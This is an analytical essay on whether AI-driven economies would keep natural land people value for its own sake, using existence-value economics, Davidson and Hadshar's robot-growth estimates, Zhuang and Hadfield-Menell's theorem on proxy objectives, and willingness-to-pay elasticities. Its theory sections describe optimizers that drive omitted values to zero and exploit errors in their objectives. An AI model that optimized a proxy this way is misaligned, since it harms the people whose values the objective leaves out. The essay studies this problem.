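# Will highly optimized AI economies preserve things valued for their own sake?

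## The question, and why natural land is the test case

A hectare of old forest earns its owner nothing, while a solar farm on the same land would bring in a steady income. Several things could keep the trees standing. A law or a clause in the deed may forbid clearing them. The owner may love the place, or the neighbours may love it enough to fight any application to build. The slope may be too steep, or the nearest power line too far away, for panels to be profitable. Or perhaps nobody has worked out what the land could earn. These cases would look the same to a visitor, but they lead to different outcomes once energy becomes more valuable, or surveying and building become cheap.

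People keep wild land, old towns and rare species partly for reasons that have nothing to do with what those things produce. It is an open question whether they would still do so in an AI-driven economy, where AI systems and robots do most of the work and make many of the decisions. Such an economy could grow much faster than today's and use every resource more thoroughly, and forecasts for nature range from near-total loss to deliberate sparing. The best evidence comes from natural land, because societies have repeatedly had to decide whether to keep it as they grew rich. Natural land here means land that nobody has converted to crops, managed pasture, plantations, buildings or mines.

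### Use value, existence value and ends

Economists divide the value of a place like a forest into parts. Use value is what something is worth for what it produces or provides, including recreation. *Natural Resource Damages* (2011), an article on the economics of compensation for environmental harm, counts hiking and birdwatching as uses of a forest, just as fishing is a use of a river. Existence value is what people would give up to keep something in existence, even if they never use or visit it. The article's example is the Grand Canyon, since most people attach some value to just knowing it is there.

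The second idea came into economics largely through John Krutilla, who worked at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. In 1958 Krutilla co-wrote a book on river development that treated the beauty of wild country as a consideration outside economic efficiency. His 1967 article "Conservation Reconsidered" made it part of economic efficiency. Banzhaf (2016) traces the change in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*. Whoever dams a canyon gives up the undammed canyon, and if people would rather have kept it, its loss is a cost of the dam just as the concrete is. Krutilla called the survival of such places "a significant part of the real income of many individuals", by which he meant people who feel poorer when a species disappears.

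Krutilla gave two further reasons to favour preservation. First, people are uncertain about what they will want later, and a dam can't be undone. Preserving the canyon keeps both options open, which has some value even to people who do not care about the canyon now but might in future. Second, markets are much better at finding substitutes for timber or hydroelectric power than for a canyon, so the canyon should become more valuable relative to the power as the economy advances. This second argument also supports keeping the hectare of forest, but only if people still want the forest and whoever decides its use counts that as a reason to keep it.

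Existence value is an amount, whereas valuing something for its own sake means wanting it as an end and not as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the idea through repeated questioning. A person asked why they want a solar farm might say for electricity, then that they want electricity for light and heat, and so on until they have no further reason to give. Some people asked why they want an old forest have no further reason to give. The economists' categories do not exactly match this distinction. Someone who walks in the forest every Sunday gets use value from it and may also want it as an end, while a parent who will never go there but wants it kept for the grandchildren's walks places a nonuse value on it that depends on somebody else's use. Economists also define existence value in various ways, as Aldred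 pointed out when proposing another definition.

A second possible confusion is between where a thing's value comes from (the thing itself, or some other source) and how people value it (as an end, or as a means). The philosopher Christine Korsgaard separated these questions in *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012, first published in 1983). Philosophers had usually treated them as one; according to *A Distinction in Value* (1999), the traditional thought was that valuing a thing for its own sake just is valuing it for the properties it has in itself. A mink coat illustrates the difference. Its value plainly depends on human bodies and tastes, yet the people who long for one would not swap it for a warmer plastic parka. Green (1996), in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, applied this distinction to nature. A person can want the old forest as an end because it is the last in the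 county, or because a great-grandmother hid in it during a war, and neither reason requires the forest to have value in a world without people.

The question is whether the things people value as ends will survive in AI-driven economies. It does not assume that nature has value apart from anyone's valuing it. Many philosophers think it does, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*, the field began in the early 1970s partly as a search for arguments for that view. Richard Routley's "last man" case of 1973, quoted in its original wording in *The Last Man* (Lamb 2018), imagines the sole survivor of a collapse painlessly destroying every living thing within reach. Routley held that this was wrong although it harmed no other human being. Readers who agree with him will find a standard based only on what people value too weak, because by that standard clearing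 the last old forest would be no loss if people had stopped caring about old forests. But evidence can bear on the narrower question of what people value, because what they want shows, at least roughly, in what they pay for, vote for and refuse to sell.

### What "highly optimized" adds to "rich"

A rich society can leave a lot of land alone because the return from using it is too small to bother with, and much that people are glad to have may have survived this way. Optimization works against this kind of neglect. It means choosing a quantity for a firm, planner or AI system to maximize, called the objective, and then looking for the use of each resource that serves it best.

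The fight over Hetch Hetchy, a valley inside Yosemite that San Francisco wanted to dam for its water supply, is a human precedent. Gifford Pinchot, who ran the United States forest service at the start of the twentieth century, told Congress during the dispute that the principle of conservation was "to take every part of the land and its resources" and put it to the use that would serve the most people. The naturalist John Muir fought the dam for years and lost. The sight of the Grand Canyon had left Pinchot "awe-struck and silent", but, as Banzhaf explains, he regarded love of wilderness as a private feeling with no place in public decisions. Once the calculation left it out, the recommendation to build followed more or less automatically. Pinchot's feelings for wild places did nothing to protect the valley because they were not part of the objective.

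Pinchot could not appraise every hectare in the country, though. *Land Use Change and Biodiversity* (Barbier, 2022) describes what happens when markets put no price on natural land itself: farms, loggers and mines keep converting it until converting more would bring no additional profit. Where they stop depends on costs. Suppose panels on the forest hectare would earn $2,000 a year, but surveying the slope, felling the trees and running a cable would cost more than an investor could ever recover. The forest stays standing, though nobody decided to keep it. Cheap robots lower the cost of felling and building. Cheap AI lowers the cost of finding the hectare, and may identify uses for it that no human owner would have thought of. More land then becomes profitable to convert, even if nobody has become greedier.

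Speed matters as well, and the most explicit estimates come from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that once machines can do all physical work, including making more machines, growth in physical production will become self-reinforcing. They expect an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, which would raise physical output once, by perhaps ten times. After that, the key measure is how long the stock of robots takes to double. The last doubling took six years. They tentatively estimate that, with today's physical technology and abundant AI to run it, the first doubling of self-replicating robots would take about a year.

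They reach this estimate in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced a little under half the value of its own plant and equipment. If factories made only more factories, they would therefore take about two years to double, and better management by AI might shorten that to a year or less. The second calculation, which they give less weight, starts from a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000. If it works day and night at twice the pace of an average labourer, it does about $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. Building new factories takes time and money, which raises the estimate to one or two years, but savings on human planning and supervision lower it to about one.

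Davidson and Hadshar present these figures in what they call a rough research note. Its main text puts the initial doubling time at about one year, but its appendix concludes with "a few years". They also think growth would speed up, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of the robot stock, until doublings took weeks or days. That speed limit is based on biology (rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, fruit flies in days) and is much more speculative. They don't regard any of this as inevitable, since people may choose to stop.

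Even growth at the slow end of the range would make it hard for societies to decide about land the way they do now. The campaign over Hetch Hetchy lasted seven years. In that time, a stock of robots that doubled every year would grow 128-fold. At the recent rate of one doubling in six years, it would slightly more than double.

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy, more than raw materials, to set the final limit. To estimate how many robots the earth could support, they assume that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the planet powers machines as efficient as human bodies. That gives a hundred trillion robots, or more than ten thousand for each person alive. Solar panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity would need to catch a quarter of the earth's sunlight to power them, and dry land makes up only about 29 percent of the earth's surface. They do not predict that anyone will build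 on this scale, and putting panels at sea would reduce the need for land. Still, an economy anywhere near that size would have a use for sunny land that looks worthless now.

### Two routes by which a thing may be kept

If neglect and high costs no longer protect the forest, and no other use of the land is worth more than the panels, the forest can survive through either explicit protection or emergent preference. Explicit protection is a stated rule that holds even when breaking it would be profitable, such as a law, a covenant in a deed, or a constraint that engineers give to an AI system. Emergent preference is a wish to preserve something, when that wish comes from wealth, culture or training rather than a stated rule. An owner who has grown rich enough not to care about the rent might have such a preference. So might an AI system that learned from human writing to steer building sites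 away from old trees, even though its instructions never mentioned trees.

A preference for keeping a forest protects it only until the profit from clearing it exceeds what the people who love it would give up to keep it. A rule has no such limit on its face, but somebody has to enforce it, and a legislature can repeal it. A rule also protects only the land it covers, while a preference can protect a meadow that no lawmaker ever thought of.

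In practice, the preference for keeping a thing is hard to separate from the law that protects it, because people who want a thing kept often get a law passed. Some Americans lose well-being when natural places are destroyed in states where they do not live, and *Existence Value and Federal Preservation Regulation* (Dana, 2019) argues that this loss can justify federal rules in the same way that pollution crossing a state line can.

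Sincere preferences may also fail to protect what people value if there is no rule. Krutilla (1967) imagined a public agency settling one site at a time by majority taste. More people want a lake for water-skiing than a free-flowing river for canoeing, so the agency builds the lake. Each such decision looks reasonable, but after enough of them there are no wild rivers left. Krutilla proposed an explicit policy that would treat the rivers as a system and reserve some for the minority, in proportion to its numbers and to how strongly its members felt. The ecologist Aldo Leopold had made a similar point about a neighbourhood where children play ball on six vacant lots. He argued that building on the first five might be development, but building on the last would be stupidity. An economy that makes such decisions quickly and separately could destroy the last of something before anyone had added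 up the earlier losses.

So it matters whether law or public taste preserved a given forest. We overrate rules if we credit the law for a forest the public would have kept anyway. The opposite mistake is to credit public taste for a forest that only an old statute saves, and someone who made it might leave the rules out of an AI-driven economy, trusting that wealth would be enough.

### What land can and cannot show

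Natural land is a better test case than most things people value for their own sake. Nobody has a good count of friendships or craft traditions over two centuries, but researchers can measure forest in hectares, and some countries have long records. The decision to develop wild land is also often irreversible. *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon* (Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) describes wild land with rare features as an asset that people can destroy but cannot produce, so its supply cannot grow to meet demand. Trees do grow back, but a country's forest area can recover while its old forest does not, so hectares alone may understate what was lost. Where land has stayed wild through a century of rising demand, it makes sense to ask what preserved it.

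The record may mislead partly because natural land is also useful. It supplies drinking water, wild food and fuel, and Barbier reports that such services make up 20 to 30 percent of the income of the rural poor. A wooded hillside above a reservoir may owe its survival to the water company. People's stated reasons don't settle why land was preserved, since people who loved a forest may have talked only about flood control when they defended it. Leopold doubted that more than 5 percent of Wisconsin's 22,000 native higher plants and animals had any economic use, and complained that when a useless creature was in danger, its admirers invented a use for it. Ornithologists, for example, warned that insects would overrun the country without songbirds.

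The historical record can't resolve the other difficulty, which is that people made every past decision to clear or keep a piece of land, and people walk in woods and can be moved by them. Even Pinchot, late in life and by then governor of Pennsylvania, preserved the last large stand of virgin hardwoods. An AI system that allocates land may have learned a similar response from its training, or it may not.

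## Theory: what maximizing does to things the objective leaves out

The decision to dam Hetch Hetchy followed from what Pinchot counted in his calculation. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out how general that pattern is. They study a person who cares about several features of the world and a machine that pursues only some of them. They prove that, under certain conditions, the machine will eventually push the person's well-being below any given level. Natural land meets some of those conditions better than it meets others.

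### The theorem

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers s = (s₁, s₂, …, s_L), one for each of the L attributes the person cares about, such as electricity, forest or quiet. The person's utility U(s), which measures how good the state is for them, rises with every attribute. A cost function C(s) also rises with every attribute, and a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. This limit represents scarce resources, since more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor, a value below which it cannot fall.

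The machine receives a proxy, an objective that depends on only some of the L attributes. It then changes the world step by step, moving only through possible states, until the proxy can go no higher. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about the route it takes, and the model does not make the machine hostile to the attributes the proxy omits.

Their first result is that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Suppose the proxy counts electricity but not forest, and some forest remains above its minimum. Removing a little of that forest leaves the proxy unchanged and frees resources to produce slightly more electricity, which raises the proxy. The process therefore had not settled.

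This might not be bad if the electricity is worth more than the forest. The main theorem shows when it is bad. It applies when, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, which here means that the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Then, for every u and every proxy that omits something, utility ends at or below u, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Where compactness fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy that a machine could maximize while utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

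Compactness is hard to check by eye, so they also give a simpler condition that guarantees it, which is essentially diminishing returns. Take the utility gained from a little more of an attribute and divide it by the resources used up. This ratio must never rise as the attribute grows, and must shrink towards zero. (Utility and cost must also each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and extra units must never become almost free.)

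### A hundred hectares

Suppose someone owns 100 hectares, with solar panels on 10 and forest on 90, and tells a machine to maximize electricity. If x hectares carry panels, 100 − x remain forest. The owner values both, and the more they have of either, the less they value another hectare of it. The table shows utility for two possible owners, one whose utility is the sum of the square roots of the two areas and one whose utility is the sum of their logarithms. The units are arbitrary, so only changes within a column are meaningful.

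| Panels (ha) | Forest (ha) | √x + √(100 − x) | ln x + ln(100 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | falls without limit |

Both owners gain from the first 40 hectares of clearing, because electricity is scarce and forest is plentiful. After that, they lose more from each cleared hectare than they gain, and once fewer than 10 hectares of forest remain, they are worse off than before the machine started. The electricity supply keeps rising throughout, so an owner who tracks only electricity will not notice the loss.

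The square-root owner's loss stops at 10.0, but the logarithmic owner's loss keeps growing, because each halving of the remaining forest hurts as much as the previous one and there is no limit to the number of halvings. Only the logarithmic owner suffers the unlimited loss in the theorem.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, all of which compete for users' limited attention. Total utility eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two of these attributes the designers put into the objective.

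### Which conditions do the work

The proof assumes that the panels and the forest compete for a resource. If the panels float at sea, the machine has no reason to clear forest, because doing so frees nothing it can use. But it also has no reason to avoid damaging the forest by accident.

Diminishing returns matter too. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example without them, in which one good is always worth twice as much as the other, however little of the other remains. On the 100 hectares, this would be an owner who always values a hectare of panels at 2 and a hectare of forest at 1. As the machine covers everything in panels, the total value to that owner rises steadily from 110 to 200, so the owner has no reason to object.

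Setting a floor under the things an objective leaves out can limit the damage. In another of Neth's examples, a world starts with two units each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 4. A machine that maximizes only happiness ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The total rises slightly because beauty cannot fall below zero. A deed that protects 30 hectares of forest would do more for the square-root owner. The machine would stop at 70 hectares of panels, where utility is 13.8, higher than at the start but below the maximum of 14.1.

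Neth also objects that compactness excludes anyone whose utility has a lower limit. If there is a worst possible world, the theorem does not apply, yet a machine could still do harm. Neth replaces compactness with a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Fully maximizing the proxy must then leave people worse off than they are now, even if their possible losses are limited. The square-root owner meets this condition, because the owner's utility is 12.6 today and would be at most 10.0 without any forest.

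Growth can break Actual Balance, which may be the most important case for an AI-driven economy. Suppose new panels produce ten times as much, so that electricity contributes √(10x). Covering all 100 hectares now gives the square-root owner 31.6, far more than today's 12.6. Leaving about nine hectares of forest would have given 33.2, the highest possible total. This owner is better off than before but has lost a forest that was worth keeping. For the logarithmic owner, no improvement in panels makes up for losing the last of the forest. We can't determine from the theory which owner real people resemble.

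The results also don't show how quickly the losses arrive, as Neth points out, because they concern the end of the process. The NeurIPS review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) raised doubts about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. A commenter on the Alignment Newsletter's summary of the paper questions whether utility maximization is a good model of how AI systems behave by default. If it isn't, a forest that the objective leaves out may survive because nothing pushes the objective to its limit.

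### When the objective includes nature

Optimization is just as thorough in pursuing what the objective does count. *Landscape efficiency frontiers for biodiversity, climate mitigation and net economic value* (Polasky et al., 2026) applied optimization to land in 146 countries, counting carbon and biodiversity as well as income from crops, grazing and timber.

*Nature's Frontiers*, a World Bank report by Damania, Polasky and colleagues (2023), describes an earlier version of the method. It divides each country into parcels and gives every parcel 13 options: natural habitat, forestry, grazing, and ten ways of growing crops that differ in irrigation, intensity and so on. Models estimate the carbon, biodiversity and net income each option would produce on each parcel, with the cost of changing from the present use subtracted from income. The optimizer weights each goal and finds the combination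 of options with the highest weighted total. Repeating this with many different weights traces an efficiency frontier, the set of landscapes in which doing better on one goal means doing worse on another.

Most countries are well inside their frontiers. Across all 146, better land use could increase climate mitigation by more than 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (over 20 percent) or net economic value by more than $350 billion (over 80 percent). Either gain is possible without a loss on the other goals, but a country can't achieve both in full. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Better land use and management could improve biodiversity, climate and economic development*, a country could on average almost double its economic or its environmental performance without sacrificing the other. The gains come partly from restoring nature on some land and partly from growing more on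 existing fields, especially in poorer countries where yields are low. Japan and Haiti have used up similarly large shares of their natural capital, but Japan gets nearly the maximum income from its land while Haiti gets far less.

How much nature remains depends on the weights. Damania and colleagues show this in a separate, much simpler model, in which a planner divides usable land between farms and nature. The farms' share is

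γ(1 − φ) / (δφ + γ(1 − φ)),

where γ measures how much farming depends on land, φ is the weight people place on nature's services relative to food, and δ is how far the planner recognizes the benefit of storing carbon. With the values they use for rich countries (γ = 0.28 and φ = 0.74), farms take about 9 percent of usable land when δ is 1. If δ falls to 0.1 they take half, and as it approaches zero they take everything.

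*Balancing land use for conservation, agriculture, and renewable energy* (Brock, Roehrdanz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that future development planned without regard to nature could affect nearly 1 million square kilometres of high-priority conservation land worldwide. Planning across sectors would reduce the conflict between development and conservation.

Counting nature this way still leaves out some of what people value in it. The 146-country model scores carbon and biodiversity but omits rivers and lakes. It gives a wood no credit for being loved for its history, and if the wood's species are common and its soil is good, the optimizer may well assign it to wheat. The 2023 version also allowed only natural habitat in protected areas, so we can't tell from it whether the weights alone would have saved those areas.

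### Prices, floors and "enough"

The weights in these models work like prices, so the simplest remedy for an omitted forest is to give it one. But a fixed price can become too low. Suppose the objective credits each hectare of standing forest with $3,000 a year, while panels would earn $2,000. A maximizer will keep the forest. If better technology triples the panels' earnings, it will clear every such hectare, because the price is the same for the last hectare as for the first. A price that rises as forest becomes scarce avoids this. In the planner model above, the logarithms make the remaining nature more valuable as it shrinks. Farm productivity therefore does not appear in the formula, and better farming leaves the division of land unchanged.

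The numbers in an objective also have to be accurate, because an optimizer will act on any error that raises its score. Damania and colleagues' data sometimes credited desert cropland with storing more carbon than the natural vegetation, so the optimizer assigned desert land to very poor crops for their carbon credit. The researchers fixed this by capping the carbon credit for cropland at the level of the natural habitat.

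A small error in the objective can be enough to make an agent neglect the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either wait at a useful intermediate step or go on to the goal, after which it spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designers give the intermediate step a reward only a twentieth as large as the goal's value, the agent that collects the most reward on average stays at the intermediate step and never reaches the goal. Similarly, an objective that gave a small reward for planting saplings might produce endless planting and no old forest.

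A floor sets a minimum that does not depend on getting the price right. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes floors for measures of human and planetary well-being, so that gains in one dimension cannot hide serious losses in another. But by the theorem's opening result, a maximizer takes everything above the floor. The deed that protects 30 hectares leaves exactly 30, although the owner would have been happiest with 50. A floor also protects only what somebody thought of in advance, and the history of legal protection shows that such rules can fail when breaking them is profitable.

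Penalizing side effects is meant to protect things nobody thought to list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a machine that must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so any gain on the proxy is a real gain. On the 100 hectares, the machine could raise output only by improving the 10 hectares of panels already there. They concede that it is hard to keep a machine from affecting a large and unknown set of things. The rule also blocks changes the owner would welcome, such as the first 40 hectares of clearing.

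Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore combine this freeze with regular revision of the objective. At each interval the person names the attributes that currently give the most and the least value for the resources they use, and the machine trades only between those. In the model this leads to the best possible state. Neth replies that people would have to measure every attribute, and if they could do that they would not need a proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantees for revising the objective without a freeze also require that the machine not change the world too quickly for people to react. Robots that multiplied as fast as Davidson and Hadshar estimate would make that condition harder to meet. Neth suggests a less demanding rule, stopping when things seem to be getting worse, but that could easily be too late for old forest.

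O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, want to give up maximizing altogether. They argue that AI built in an economy devoted to growth will pursue growth too. They recommend satisficing instead, which means meeting several thresholds at once without taking any single goal to the extreme. Doing well on one threshold cannot make up for missing another. Their model is Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", which sets a minimum for human needs and a maximum for pressure on the planet. They would enforce the maximum with caps on energy or material use and with taxes on environmental damage.

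On the 100 hectares, satisficing might mean using at least 40 hectares for electricity and keeping forest on at least 40. This improves on a bare floor, because once there is enough electricity there is no reason to clear the forest down to its minimum. But the forest is safe only because it has its own threshold. A machine told only to produce enough electricity could still clear the oldest trees for its panels. O'Neill and colleagues do not test their proposal in a model. They find it "harder to imagine" disaster from an AI told to get humanity into the Doughnut than from one told to maximize GDP. That is reasonable but well short of a proof.

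Growth has also paid for conservation, and restoring nature is expensive. Damania and colleagues use typical costs of about $2,400 a hectare for forests outside the tropics and $33,000 for inland wetlands, before adjusting for local wages. In *Sustainable landscape efficiency frontiers and current performance*, a figure from the 146-country study, the landscapes with the highest environmental scores often lose money, because the transition costs more than the land then earns. Somebody has to cover that loss from other income. Raising yields, which spares land, also takes investment. O'Neill and colleagues counter that savings from efficiency tend to lead to more production, and that explosive growth would probably outweigh those savings. Japan's depleted natural capital suggests that wealth alone is not enough. A cap on clearing seems better suited to the problem than a cap on growth, because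 it limits the loss of natural land without capping the income that can pay for conservation.

### Many owners instead of one machine

Real economies have many owners, who do not all want the same thing. If a hundred people owned a hectare each, one who loved the trees could refuse every offer, and the objective for that hectare would then include forest. Legislatures set legal minimums, which voters can revise. Most countries are also far inside their frontiers, which shows that present economies are poor at maximizing even what they do count. Damania and Russ, in *Countries can grow in harmony with protecting the planet*, say there is no "magic wand" to make landscapes efficient and that the gains will require policies and incentives.

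However, a market behaves much more like the machine when nobody can charge for a thing. The conversion of unpriced land that Barbier describes can happen without a central planner. An owner who loves the trees can protect only their own hectare, and only while they can do without the income. O'Neill and colleagues note that markets respond to people's ability to pay, but existence value is hard to pay for even when people have the money. A million strangers might each be willing to give a dollar to keep a forest they will never see, but each can leave the payment to the others, while a developer can pay the whole sum alone.

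The resemblance may grow as economies develop. According to the University of Minnesota's *The same land may hold a secret for climate, wildlife, and economies* (2026), wealthier countries have fewer easy gains left because they already extract much of the economic value their land can provide. AI could increase this extraction and make owners more alike. If all hundred owners handed their land to systems that maximize financial returns, the refusals would stop, except where an owner had given other instructions or the system had learned to care about forests without being told to.

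## Theory: the value of keeping land against the value of using it

Unlike an AI system that credits each hectare of forest with a fixed sum, people will probably pay more to keep the forest as they grow richer. But solar panels may also earn more in a richer economy. If no law protects the forest, its survival depends on whether the amount people will pay grows faster than the amount the panels earn. Economists have a rule for how the amount people will pay grows, and hundreds of surveys from which to estimate that growth.

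### The relative price rule

Suppose people's well-being depends on market goods, G, and on nature, N, which nobody buys and everybody shares. Economists usually combine the two in a constant-elasticity utility function:

U = [αG^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)N^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on goods. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well goods make up for lost nature. If σ is large, people who lose some forest are fairly content with extra goods, but if it is close to zero, almost no amount of extra goods will make up for the loss. In this function, σ is assumed to stay the same however rich people become and however little nature is left.

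The most a person would pay for a little more nature is the quantity of goods they could give up for it without being worse off. Drupp, Meya and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences*, show that with this function the amount is

V = ((1 − α)/α) × (G/N)^(1/σ).

V depends only on the ratio of goods to nature. If all income is spent on goods and nature stays fixed, a 1 percent rise in income raises V by 1/σ percent. That percentage is by definition the income elasticity of willingness to pay, ξ. So ξ is the inverse of the elasticity of substitution, σ. When goods are a poor substitute for forest, a person with plenty of goods will give up a lot of them for a little more forest.

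Over time, this gives the relative price rule:

growth in the relative value of nature = ξ × (growth of market goods − growth of nature)

Relative value means value measured in market goods. If ξ is 0.6, incomes grow by 2 percent a year and forest area shrinks by 1 percent a year, the relative value of each remaining hectare rises by 1.8 percent a year. Two-thirds of that rise comes from higher incomes and the rest from scarcity.

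The two imaginary owners of 100 hectares both fit this function. The square-root owner has σ = 2 and so an income elasticity of 0.5, while the logarithmic owner has σ = 1 and an income elasticity of 1. Enough goods can compensate for the loss of all nature if σ is above 1, but not if it is 1 or less. An estimate of the income elasticity is therefore evidence about which owner real people resemble.

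### Estimates of the elasticity

The largest body of evidence comes from contingent valuation, in which researchers ask people what they would pay for an environmental improvement, such as a cleaner river or a protected wood. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, started from 2,174 articles published since 2000. They kept the 396 studies, covering 74 countries, that reported average willingness to pay and average income in comparable form, which gave 735 pairs of averages. They regressed the logarithm of willingness to pay on the logarithm of income, so the slope is the elasticity, and adjusted for the good being valued and the survey method.

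Their central estimate is 0.59, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.72. This implies a σ of about 1.7, closer to the square-root owner than to the logarithmic one. An earlier version, *Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2024), estimated 0.79, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.97, using 861 pairs from 402 studies. The published version uses a revised sample and adjusts for more differences among the surveys. Its figure is the better one to use, but the drop of a quarter shows how much the estimate depends on these choices. With almost no adjustments, the published data give only 0.38.

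To apply the rule, Drupp and colleagues also needed growth rates for income and nature. World income per head grew by 1.82 percent a year from 1993 to 2016. Their proxy for nature, an average of trends in forest area, wildlife populations, extinction risk, air quality and climate, fell by 1.01 percent a year. The relative value of nature therefore rose by about 1.7 percent a year (2.2 percent in the earlier version). The estimate for forests alone is lower, at 1.3 percent, because forest area shrank by only 0.11 percent a year, and nearly all of that rise comes from income growth. Heckenhahn and Drupp (2022) estimated a rise of over 4 percent a year for ecosystem services in Germany, but from only 36 studies of willingness to pay.

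Even at 1.3 percent a year, a hectare of standing forest would be worth 47 percent more relative to goods after 30 years. The World Bank's accounts of national wealth hold the value per hectare constant, and Drupp and colleagues calculate that the rule would raise the forests' total non-timber value over a century by about 40 percent. The Dutch government already assumes a rise of 1 percent a year when it appraises projects. If an AI system followed a similar instruction, the value it assigned to the forest would grow with people's incomes, though perhaps too slowly.

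The elasticity of 0.59 covers more than existence value, because the surveys include flood control and clean air as well as rare species, and nearly half of the payments relate partly to recreation. Separate estimates run from 0.43 for water purification to 0.87 for spiritual and religious values, but this is weak evidence that the less useful services matter more as people grow richer. The margins of error overlap, the spiritual estimate rests on only 57 observations, and recreation, which is a use, comes out at 0.74, almost the same as biodiversity.

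It also matters whether the elasticity changes with income. It is 0.67 in the lowest-income quarter of the sample and 1.91 in the highest-income quarter. If the higher figure were right, rich people would devote a growing share of their income to nature. But its margin of error is wide, and the 2024 version's estimate for the top quarter was 1.27, with a margin of error that included zero. Estimates also differ by continent, from 0.28 in Asia to 0.82 in Europe.

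A direct experiment by Drupp and colleagues produced a much higher income elasticity. They asked more than 2,000 Germans to choose repeatedly between income and donations for planting forest trees, at a different tree price each time. Some choices were hypothetical and others involved real money. For the roughly 1,500 people whose choices were consistent enough to analyse, the median σ was about 0.4, which implies an income elasticity of 2.5. On this evidence, the typical participant is more attached to forest than even the logarithmic owner.

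The two results are hard to reconcile. The experiment varied the price of trees but not people's incomes, so it yields an income elasticity only if the constant-elasticity function is correct. People dividing a small sum between themselves and a good cause may also split it in a habitual proportion, whatever a tree costs, which would make goods and trees look like poor substitutes. The surveys compare populations with different incomes, but those populations also differ in many other ways, and what people say they would pay may not be reliable.

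### If incomes rose a thousandfold

This illustration extends the rule to an economy 1,000 times the size of today's, with the same human population and area of forest. At the start, everyone who cares about the hectare of forest would together pay $3,000 a year to keep it, and panels on it would earn $2,000 a year. If people's incomes also rise 1,000-fold, their willingness to pay rises 59-fold at an elasticity of 0.59 (1,000^0.59 ≈ 59) and 251-fold at the earlier estimate of 0.8.

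Land rent is what a piece of land earns per year in its most profitable use. How much it rises depends on whether AI will make land scarce. If output grows 1,000-fold and landowners keep receiving the same share of it, rent on a fixed area also rises 1,000-fold, to $2 million for the hectare. If the economy finds ways to need less land, rent will rise more slowly than output. For example, if rent rises with the square root of output, or about 32-fold, the hectare earns roughly $63,000.

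The break-even condition for clearing the first hectare is

V₀ × y^ξ = R,

where V₀ is today's willingness to pay, y is the number of times people's incomes multiply, and R is the new rent. If the left side is larger, the forest is worth more standing. When people's incomes keep pace with output, this becomes a comparison of two exponents. Rent that is a constant share of output rises with output to the power 1, so any elasticity below 1 loses eventually, however large a lead the forest starts with. After 1,000-fold growth, an elasticity of 0.59 is enough only if the forest was worth 17 times the rent at the beginning. Against square-root rent the elasticity has to be at least 0.5 for the forest to keep its lead. The central estimate of 0.59 passes, but its interval extends down to 0.45.

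Clearing could stop before the whole forest is gone. If the same numbers hold for every hectare, each one cleared makes the rest scarcer and more valuable, and clearing should stop when V₀ × (y/s)^ξ = R, where s is the share of the forest still standing. The table gives that share. The calculation takes people's incomes as given and assumes that whoever decides counts everyone's willingness to pay in full.

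| Rise in people's incomes | Elasticity | Value of keeping the first hectare | Forest kept if panels earn $63,000 | Forest kept if panels earn $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 0.59 | $177,000 | all | 2% |
| 1,000-fold | 0.8 | $754,000 | all | 30% |
| 100-fold | 0.59 | $45,000 | 57% | 0.2% |
| 100-fold | 0.8 | $119,000 | all | 3% |

In the lower two rows the economy still grows 1,000-fold, but the incomes of people who care about the forest rise only 100-fold. This could happen if most output went into building more machines, or to firms and AI systems whose objectives give the forest no value. Willingness to pay then rises only 15-fold at the lower elasticity and 40-fold at the higher one. With square-root rent and an elasticity of 0.59, the forest loses almost half its area, whereas it would survive whole if those incomes also rose 1,000-fold.

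Distribution among people has a similar effect. Imagine that one person in every 1,000 receives all the new income and everyone else stays as they are. That person's income rises about a million-fold, but with an elasticity of 0.59 their willingness to pay rises only about 3,500-fold, and the total for the group rises 4.5-fold instead of 59-fold. (An elasticity above 1 would reverse this, since a few very rich people would then pay more than many moderately rich ones.)

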